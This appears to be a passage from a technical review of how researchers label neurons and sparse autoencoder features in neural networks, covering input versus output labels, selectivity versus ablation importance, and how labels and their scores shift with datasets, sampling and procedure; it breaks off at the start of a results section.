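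Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a patch could remove half of a tiny preference without affecting behaviour. But the model's preference in these sentences is usually large, with average odds of about 33 to 1. The patch removes 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, which leaves odds of about 6 to 1. This is a real change, though usually too small to alter the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment on factual recall is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

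The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the result. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion. Grant and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the reply, note that a dormant direction doesn't vary across normal inputs, so activating it always creates an unnatural state. Makelov and colleagues concede that layer 8 might contain two real signals that cancel out, but consider this unlikely. A successful patch shows what the network can do with a signal, but anyone labelling a unit needs further evidence, such as an effect from patching the whole layer, to show that the network normally does it.

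### Separate labels for inputs and outputs

A label may describe what activates a neuron or what the neuron does to the output, and the two can differ. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that activates on text about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, the two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

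One study compared three ways of finding a label for a unit. The first gives a language model the texts that activate the unit most. The second uses a single matrix multiplication to calculate which words the unit's outgoing weights promote or suppress. The third amplifies the unit on 32 random prompts and records which words' scores change most. For the second and third methods, a language model turns the list of words into a label.

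They tested the labels on neurons and sparse autoencoder features from four language models:

- In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five that didn't. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more strongly on average.
- In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit and two random units while the model continued prompts such as "I think". The label passed if a language model could use it to pick out the texts from the right unit, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

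Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all three sources usually did better on both tests than labels from any one source. The best scores on the output test were about 66% for features in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for units in the layers of neurons.

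Both tests are lenient. A unit that responds only to dalmatians would probably pass the input test with the label "dog", because sentences about dogs would activate it more than sentences about furniture. In the output test, a vague label only has to fit the unit better than it fits two random units.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The other 13 pairs had no clear connection. Using only one label per feature would have lost information in many of these cases.

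Output labels can also help researchers find inputs that activate a unit. For each of 1,850 features that had never been active in a large dataset, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built about 1,600 short texts from the feature's output labels and word lists. In the residual stream, 62% of the features became active on at least one of their texts, compared with 9% in the layers of neurons.

### The four scores in FADE

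Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score a label in four ways, three for inputs and one for outputs:

- Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the label activate the unit more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness makes a similar comparison using existing texts, which a language model has sorted by whether they show the property.
- Purity is the average precision on those existing texts, so it is low if unrelated texts also activate the unit strongly.
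- Faithfulness measures how far changing the unit's activation can increase the property in the model's output.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × ROC area − 1|, so they share the ROC area's weakness with rare properties. On their full test datasets, example neuron A would have a responsiveness of 0.58 and a purity of 0.38, while neuron B would have a responsiveness of 0.85 and a purity of 0.016. Clarity detects a different problem, as with one feature that responded to the phrase "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, but sentences written from the label were usually about the wrong kind of belt.

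For faithfulness, Puri and colleagues multiply the activation by several factors, including negative ones, and have a language model judge how many of the resulting texts show the property. If R₀ is the share when the activation is zero and R_max is the highest share for any factor, then

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀)

with negative results counted as zero. If the share rises from 2% to 19%, faithfulness is 0.17 ÷ 0.98 = 0.17.

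They applied the scores to 1,000 neurons and 1,000 sparse autoencoder features from layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2, with labels based on activating texts:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The neurons' labels describe inputs fairly well but give almost no information about what the neurons can make the model write. The comparison with features is less fair than it looks, because Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's current activation, which does little if that activation is near zero, but set each feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation. The score also misses neurons that suppress a property, and it doesn't measure whether the altered text still makes sense.

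Low faithfulness can also mean that a unit has an effect its label doesn't describe. In another comparison, which used sparse autoencoder features, labels based on the words a feature promotes had higher faithfulness than labels based on activating texts (0.29 compared with 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57).

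## Selectivity compared with causal importance

Researchers looking for neurons to label often start with the most selective ones, which respond much more strongly to one class of input than to others. They assume that the network also relies on these neurons most. The argument has three steps:

1. A network that classifies images must distinguish between the classes.
2. A neuron that responds to only one class provides information that helps with this.
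3. Later layers will therefore use the neuron, and losing it will hurt the network more than losing an unselective one.

A neuron that responds selectively to a class carries information about that class, but this doesn't show that the network depends on the neuron to recognize it. Other neurons may provide the same information, or later layers may combine many neurons that each respond to several classes.

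The "sentiment neuron" is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes this neuron, one of 4,096 units in a language model. Its activations on film reviews form two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on its activation classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the neuron holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment. But the difference shows only that the other units add little to what the neuron already provides, and they might provide the same information without it.

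### Damage to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested the argument on three image networks: a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer one for photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and compared the resulting drop in performance on test images with the unit's class selectivity index. They chose zero because it reduced performance less in their CIFAR-10 networks than setting units to their mean activations.

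The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so removing more selective units from the CIFAR-10 network tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than unselective ones. Mutual information also predicted damage poorly, though the two were somewhat related in the earliest and latest CIFAR-10 layers.

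Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation made networks more robust to the removal of many units. It also lowered the units' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class. The researchers suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful. This evidence is indirect, because batch normalisation changes much else about how a network learns.

### Damage to individual classes

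A small change in overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from image networks and measured accuracy for each class. One unit, in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, losing 23 points on one of them lowers the average by 0.06 points.

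Many units had effects like this. In the same layer, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point, but for more than half the units, it lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops, one per class, may be large for any unit, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer. The largest drop was generally smaller for these directions than for single units.

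Measured this way, removing more selective units does more damage, but the relationship is weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of about −0.22, which is apparently negative because the underlying data record a loss of accuracy as a negative number. Some highly selective units were critical to one class, while many were unimportant. Barrett and Morcos also co-wrote the earlier study, but the two sets of results conflict little. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts overall damage, so the apparent disagreement comes from how each study measured damage.

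Selectivity was more useful for predicting which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet, then used it to predict that class for each unit in two other copies. Using only each unit's selectivity for every class, it was right for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Accuracy on individual classes is therefore a better test of a label than overall accuracy, since the label "bed" predicts which scenes the network should classify less accurately without the unit.

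### Redundancy and the sentiment neuron

Removing one unit at a time can also miss the importance of units that duplicate each other. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that removing two units together from a small network often did more damage than the two separate removals combined. They also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

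Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed neurons cumulatively. They trained 35 to 50 copies of each of several small networks and ranked the neurons by mutual information with the class. They also ranked them by a measure of selectivity that compares a neuron's activity on one class with its activity overall:

KL selectivity = the highest value, over all classes y, of Σ P(f | y) log₂ [P(f | y) ÷ P(f)]

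Example neuron A scores 1.65 bits and B scores 3.43 bits when the classes are "property present" and "property absent". Like the difference of means, this measure ranks B above A despite B's false alarms.

Amjad and colleagues then removed neurons from the top or bottom of each ranking and, for comparison, removed random neurons. Within a single layer, removing the most informative neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the least informative did less. This pattern held in ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero or a positive number, but was less clear with sigmoid activation functions or batch normalisation.

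In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Mutual information correctly predicted which neurons mattered, but so would any statistic that distinguishes active neurons from dead ones. In the fourth hidden layer, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full performance, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 to destroy it. Ablating any one of those neurons would probably have had little effect.

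The sentiment neuron also has substitutes. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing it had only a marginal effect on a classifier's ability to recognise sentiment, and sometimes improved it. The same classifier did better with 100 randomly chosen neurons than with the sentiment neuron. A group of neurons can work well even if none of them is selective. If 101 neurons each indicated the right sentiment 60% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. Real neurons make correlated errors, so the gain would be smaller.

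*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) cites this experiment as a case where ablating a selective neuron did almost no harm. This overstates the result, because the classifier is separate from the language model. The experiment shows that the classifier can detect sentiment without the neuron, but not that the language model can write or predict text equally well without it.

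Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the units' final activations depend heavily on the end of the text. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, so its last value may reflect a review's closing words more than its overall verdict. A threshold on that value can still work well if most reviews end with the same sentiment they began with.

### Comparisons across layers

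When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons across the whole network instead of within each layer, removing the neurons with the least mutual information with the class now did more damage than removing random ones. Most of the low-information neurons were in the first layer, where they detected general patterns that the next layer combined into more informative ones. Neurons in the second layer had more information about the class, but many were redundant.

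An invented example with six neurons shows how this can reverse a correlation:

| Neuron | Selectivity | Rise in errors if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.1 | 5 points |
| Layer 1, second | 0.2 | 6 points |
| Layer 1, third | 0.3 | 7 points |
| Layer 2, first | 0.6 | 1 point |
| Layer 2, second | 0.7 | 2 points |
| Layer 2, third | 0.8 | 3 points |

The rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues use it to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues.

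This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each layer. The negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none, so selectivity did not predict greater damage within layers either. Redundancy may account for some of the remaining difference, because Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time for this test. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, which weakened the relationship in Amjad and colleagues' networks.

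### Networks trained to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the other units have adapted to. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

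A negative α discourages selectivity, and a positive α encourages it. A ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet in the ordinary way had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried. With α at 5, the ResNet18's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

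A network could avoid the penalty by shifting selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted sum of its units. The selectivity of this sum generally fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply shifted their selectivity to combinations. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which could still represent classes along selective directions even if their individual units were less selective.

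The experiment is good evidence that image networks can work without highly selective units. It is weaker evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way, which may rely on selective units even though they could have learned to work without them.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues asked why networks learn selective units if they don't need them. They tracked a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

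Ranadive and colleagues removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In most early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, but removing random units did more damage at every stage. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Selectivity and importance are therefore related near the output, where the network assigns a class.

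Ranadive and colleagues also applied a strong penalty on selectivity, with α at −20, to the early and middle layers. Starting it at the beginning of training significantly lowered accuracy, and the network didn't recover while the penalty lasted. Starting it after one or more epochs had little effect. They conclude that selective units in these layers are mostly left over from an early stage when they were useful. The mechanism is uncertain. They suggest that later layers initially copy simple class signals from earlier ones, but such a strong penalty might also disrupt the first epoch in ways unrelated to the loss of selectivity. With α at −1, starting at the beginning made little difference.

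### Units that linear probes favour

If selectivity is a poor guide to importance, a probe that relies on selective units may identify the wrong ones. Hayne and colleagues tested this in four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they divided the units into 16 equal-sized groups that differed in selectivity, measured as the difference in mean activation between that class and the others, and in overall activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set its activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

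The most accurate probes used units that were either much more or much less active on the class than on other images. But ablation did the most damage when it removed units that were both selective for the class and highly active in general. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on pictures of bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, removing a group never lowered its rank by more than 60 places in any layer. Removing units that were less active on the class had no effect, although probes could easily identify the class from them.

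Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak relationships between selectivity and causal importance because they ignored how active units were and combined units from different layers. But their own result comes partly from zero ablation, which changes a highly active unit more than a quiet one. Zero ablation barely affects units that go quiet when a bookcase appears, so it can't show whether the network uses that low activity as a signal.

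Antverg and Belinkov found something similar in M-BERT, where the neurons that were easiest to read were often not the ones with the largest effect. The sentiment neuron's 92.30% accuracy is also a probing result, so it doesn't measure whether the model uses the neuron.

### Repeatable rankings in language models

The image-network studies date from 2018 to 2023 and use networks far smaller than current models. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* supports a modified version of the claim about sentiment. It reports that, in a range of models, a single direction in activation space captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Intervening on this direction changed the models' output, both in simple tasks and on a standard sentiment dataset. A direction can involve many neurons, so the finding doesn't depend on a single sentiment neuron.

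In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether common ways of ranking units identify the ones a model can do without. They ranked every unit in the main layers of five language models with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They then removed the lowest-ranked 30% by setting their incoming weights to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

One ranking used each unit's mean activation, ignoring its sign. Another, called Wanda, combined the size of a unit's weights with the typical size of its inputs. Two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, worked backwards from the model's predictions to estimate each unit's contribution. A combined ranking averaged a unit's position in the two attribution rankings. To measure repeatability, Eswar and colleagues compared rankings based on 8 texts with rankings based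 on 128. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose normal perplexity is 10.6:

| Ranking | Repeatability (rank correlation) | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Combined attribution | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Random | – | 762,286 |

The two most repeatable rankings were by far the worst of the five, and removing units according to either one left the model useless. Mean activation is repeatable because a unit that is highly active on a few texts is usually highly active on others too, but that doesn't mean the model needs the unit. Even the combined ranking led to the removal of many units that the model needed. Average accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 67% to 39% with the combined ranking, compared with 30% for mean activation.

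Like repeatability, agreement between methods was not a reliable sign of a good ranking. In this model, rankings by mean activation, weight size and Wanda agreed well with one another, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88, but all three performed badly and correlated negatively with the attribution rankings. This weakens the premise of Fan and colleagues' study, that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative, at least when the methods rely on similar statistics.

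Comparing units across layers is a problem here too, because each ranking covered the whole model. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed random units but took the same number from each layer as an attribution method had. With the layer counts from relevance propagation, perplexity was 459, better than the 830 from removing the units that method selected. With the counts from integrated gradients, it was 1,301, much worse than the 97.8 from removing that method's selected units. Removing random units from anywhere in the model gave 762,286. Much of the advantage of attribution therefore comes from finding layers where removing units does less damage, and mean activation might do better if it only had to rank units within a layer.

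The results also varied between models. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of units with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the same share by the combined ranking raised it to 46.1. When Eswar and colleagues removed 15%, however, perplexity rose to 680 with mean activation and 60 with the combined ranking.

These rankings measure general importance, not whether a unit encodes a particular property. Perplexity averages over all kinds of text, and overall accuracy averages over all kinds of scene, so a unit that matters only for days of the week could rank near the bottom even if it is essential for processing a sentence about Thursday.

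## Labels that change with the dataset or the procedure

A neuron's label can change even when the network stays the same. The researcher may have tested too few inputs, so one label scored highest by chance. The new dataset may come from a different population, such as computer code instead of novels. Or the researcher may have changed the procedure, for instance by having another language model write the label.

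A label change caused by too few inputs shows only that the evidence was weak, and more inputs from the same population should show which label fits better. A change caused by the procedure is not evidence about the neuron, because the neuron and the population are the same. If two reasonable procedures give incompatible labels, we should have little confidence in either. A change caused by a different population is harder to interpret. The original label may have been wrong, or the neuron may respond to one property in novels and another in code, as the patterns that annotators saw in BERT's neurons suggested. In the second case, each label can be right within its own domain, but it should be stated with that domain.

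### Error margins in a search over many labels

Yan and colleagues treat a label's score on a test dataset as an estimate of its score on the whole population. For a single label, they give a margin r that the error exceeds with a probability of at most δ. For accuracy on n inputs, the margin is

r = √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

For the area under the ROC curve, it also depends on the base rate p:

r = √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2p(1 − p)n))

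The formula for accuracy also applies to precision, recall and intersection over union (IoU), except that n is the number of inputs in the score's denominator. For precision, these are the inputs that activate the neuron.

A labelling method tries many labels and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours labels that scored well by luck. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, each label has at most a 0.005% chance of exceeding its margin, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%.

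These are the margins for example neurons A and B with 10,000 inputs, at 95% confidence. The columns for 1,000 labels are calculated as if every candidate were as common as the neuron's own property.

| Score | A, one label | A, 1,000 labels | B, one label | B, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
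| Recall | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

B's property has a base rate of 0.1%, so the dataset contains only about ten examples of it. Since the ROC area must lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.73 rules out very little. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 530,000 inputs. The number of candidate labels matters less, because the formula uses its logarithm. Going from 1,000 labels to 20,000, the size of CLIP-Dissect's word list, widens the margin by only 13%.

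The winning label can be worse than the best candidate by up to twice the margin, because its score may be too high while the best candidate's is too low. For A's ROC area, the difference could be as large as 0.21.

Yan and colleagues suggest switching to a score with a smaller margin when a property is rare. The table makes this look more helpful than it is. B's IoU has a margin of 0.06 but is only 0.018. Accuracy has the smallest margin, but always answering "absent" can raise it to 0.999.

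The margins are also cautious, because they have to hold for any neuron. If the dataset contains ten examples of B's property and B's true recall is 0.9, the measured recall will be within 0.2 of that in about 99% of samples. For an on-or-off neuron, the error in the ROC area is about half the error in recall. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that the ROC area became accurate faster in the final layer of ResNet-50 than in their simulations, which they attribute to how well these neurons separate their classes.

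All of this assumes the inputs are a random sample from the population of interest. With enough photographs from one collection, the margin becomes tiny, but it still applies only to photographs from that collection.

### Bootstrap sets of plausible labels

Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on one ResNet-50 neuron with test datasets of different sizes. The label was "python" with 100 images, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000. To show this kind of uncertainty, they replace the single label with a set of plausible ones, using a technique called the bootstrap:

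1. Draw inputs at random from the test dataset, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is as large as the original.
2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the label.
3. Do this 100 times.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to the set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Suppose the runs produce "python" 61 times, "snake" 25 times, "reptile" 10 times and "sculpture" 4 times. The set then contains the first three labels, which cover 96 of the 100 runs. The procedure takes little extra computation, because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

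Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to two labelling methods and three image networks. The table shows how often the most frequent label came up, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
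| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.9 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.6 | 27.8% | 7.0 |

Which method is more stable depends on the network. On ConvNeXt-Base, a slightly different sample of images would usually have changed Network Dissection's label. How much this matters depends on how different the new label is from the old one, but a change from "python" to "snake" counts the same as a change from "python" to "sculpture".

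Yan and colleagues prove that the set is likely to include the right label if that label is among the candidates and its true score is higher than every other candidate's by a fixed amount. The right label can be missing only if it was chosen in five or fewer of the 100 runs. But the proof assumes that the runs are independent, and they all reuse the same inputs. If every photograph of a dog in the dataset also shows a lead, the same will be true in every resampled dataset, and the method may choose "dog" in all 100 runs for a neuron that responds to leads.

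### Automated scores for sparse autoencoder features

When a language model writes and scores the labels, the researcher must also make choices such as which examples the model sees. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these choices affect the scores of sparse autoencoder features, using roughly 100 to 270 features per experiment from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model wrote a label from up to ten texts that strongly activated a feature. A scoring model, the same throughout, then tested the label in four ways. Simulation is the correlation score OpenAI used for GPT-4's labels, and purity is the score of that name in FADE. Detection is the ROC area for telling activating texts from random ones, and fuzzing is the ROC area for judging whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

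They varied one choice at a time and measured each score's reliability:

reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A reliability of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the choice changes. A reliability near 0 means that one feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features do, so a high score says little about the feature. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance.) In each cell, the figure for Pythia-160M comes before the one for Apertus-8B:

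| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts drawn from one corpus | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| The corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

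Rewording a label had little effect except on fuzzing. Drawing new texts had a large effect, even though each draw took ten texts from the same 100 that activated the feature most. Reliability was essentially zero for simulation and purity.

A label's score can vary widely even when the label itself barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Comparing the wording of the labels would not have revealed the variation in simulation scores.

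Feature rankings can also be unstable even when averages are stable. Across the five draws in Pythia, average detection stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the ten best features in one draw shared, on average, less than one feature with the ten best in another, about twice what chance would produce. In Apertus, the overlap was no better than chance. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for further study would be choosing them largely at random.

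Average simulation scores varied across the five draws in a similar pattern in Pythia (0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12) and Apertus (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13). The similarity is unlikely to be an accident, because the models are unrelated. Something about each draw, perhaps a shared random seed that selected texts of similar rank, probably shifted the scores of all features together. Such a shift lowers this measure of reliability without changing the order of the features, so part of the near-zero result may be an artefact. The shift can't explain all of it, because the top ten features by simulation score also overlapped no more than expected by chance.

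Much of the instability probably comes from scoring each feature on so few texts. Averaging Pythia detection scores over five draws would raise reliability from 0.18 to 5 × 0.18 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.18) = 0.52, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. If the true reliability is zero, averaging won't raise it.

The results also affect comparisons between sparse autoencoders. Van der Ben and colleagues estimate that differences between three designs accounted for 3% or less of the variance in seven of eight cases, and 15% in the other. They attribute the rest to the corpus, the draw, the labelling model and the wording. These shares are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices, and features from different autoencoders can't be matched one to one.

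Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat an evaluation with several random draws before interpreting it. They suggest caution if reliability is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top features is less than twice what would be expected by chance. A score that passes this check is repeatable but may still not measure the right thing. They tested only one scoring model and one layer of each network, so other set-ups may be more or less stable.

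### Labels from different populations

The clearest example of a label that changes with the population comes from image networks. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to one network trained to recognise scenes. They used photographs from ADE20k, a collection with many interiors and landscapes, and then from Pascal, which has more animals and vehicles. In both cases 123 neurons scored above the method's threshold, and about half of these received very different labels. Some examples, with the IoU of each label in brackets:

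| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | Runway (0.07) | Aeroplane (0.19) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.07) | Horse (0.17) |
| 257 | Tent (0.04) | Bus (0.28) |
| 384 | Washer (0.04) | Bicycle (0.20) |

"Runway" and "aeroplane" are at least related, but "tent" and "bus" are not. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons don't explain such pairs, because a label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other. For neuron 239, the Pascal label "horse" scored 0.01 on ADE20k, and the ADE20k label "pool table" scored 0 on Pascal.

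That argument is weak, because IoU depends on how common a property is. Suppose a neuron outlines both pool tables and horses perfectly, and pool tables cover 40 times as many pixels as horses in a collection. The neuron's IoU for "horse" is then 1/41, or 0.024, which is below the IoU threshold even though the neuron never misses a horse. Some properties do differ widely in frequency between the two collections. Dogs, for example, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. Network Dissection also recalculates its activation threshold for each collection, so if a collection contains nothing that strongly activates the neuron, the method labels the neuron's weaker activations instead.

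A better test would use pictures of horses and pool tables from both ADE20k and Pascal. If neuron 239 activates on horses from both datasets but not on pool tables, "horse" is the right label and ADE20k had too few horses. If it activates on both horses and pool tables, it is polysemantic. If it activates on horses in Pascal but not in ADE20k, the label holds only for Pascal-like photographs, and the neuron may be responding to something that accompanies horses there, such as a rider or a fence.

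The same problem affects directions in activation space. For each of 32 properties, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each collection. Both classifiers usually recognised the property well in the collection they were trained on, but their directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means identical directions). As with other probes, different weights don't prove that the network stores the property differently.

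Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to use test datasets similar to the network's training data. Neither of their own datasets was very close. When they retrained the network's final layer on each dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions, it matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Deliberate tampering with the test images can also change labels. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), it changed every label for objects, parts, scenes and materials in one network, though labels for colours and textures were more robust.

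The labels given to language-model features can also change with the dataset. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled features using general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. One Pythia feature received labels about bacteria and disease in ordinary text, and about computer viruses in code. Its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and van der Ben and colleagues suggest that it responds to a broader idea of viruses or infection. If so, both labels were too narrow but not really wrong. An Apertus feature was labelled as responding to titles and headings in one corpus, passive constructions in Wikipedia and assembly language in code. These labels have no obvious connection, so the feature may be polysemantic or the labels may be poor.

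Domain-specific features can't explain all the variation between corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text, and found that the top ten features by simulation overlapped less than chance would predict. Few features respond to only one of these collections, so the difference more likely comes from the particular texts each sample happened to contain.

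### Calibrated concept profiles

Instead of taking whatever population a dataset provides, a researcher can specify one. Wilam does this in a method called a calibrated concept profile, which measures how strongly each neuron responds to a named concept. The concepts are constructs of the programming language Python, such as a "for" loop, which repeats a block of code. The method works like this:

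1. List what can vary around the construct, such as variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring statements. Generate prompts that vary each factor at the rate found in 253,398 public Python files, and keep a record of every choice.
2. Generate two sets of prompts. In set A, the construct has its normal role, so "for" begins a loop. In set B, the same token appears in another role, such as inside a comment, a piece of quoted text or a name.
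3. Generate a third set, C, of ordinary code with no particular construct in mind. Use it to measure how much each neuron's activation usually varies at each kind of position.
4. Express the activations on sets A and B in units of that ordinary spread, and subtract the average for B from the average for A. The result is one number per neuron, and together these numbers form the profile.
5. Draw the prompts a second time and compute a second profile. The distance between the two profiles is the noise unit.

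If a neuron's average activation is 3 on loops and 2 on "for" in comments, and its ordinary spread is 0.5, its entry in the profile is (3 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 2. A neuron that responds only to the word "for" has the same average in both sets, so its entry is zero. Set B removes what the token alone can explain, as a control task does for a probe.

To compare two profiles, Wilam uses the cosine of the angle between them:

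distance = √(2(1 − cosine))

A cosine of 0.986, for example, gives a distance of 0.17. If another profile is 0.34 away, it has moved by two noise units.

Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 neurons, and built prompts for 188 constructs. Sets A and B each contained 720 prompts per draw. Before reading any profile, Wilam checked that it was larger than profiles made by shuffling the A and B labels or by comparing two halves of the same set. All 31 constructs that could be checked this way passed easily.

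### Results for OpenCoder

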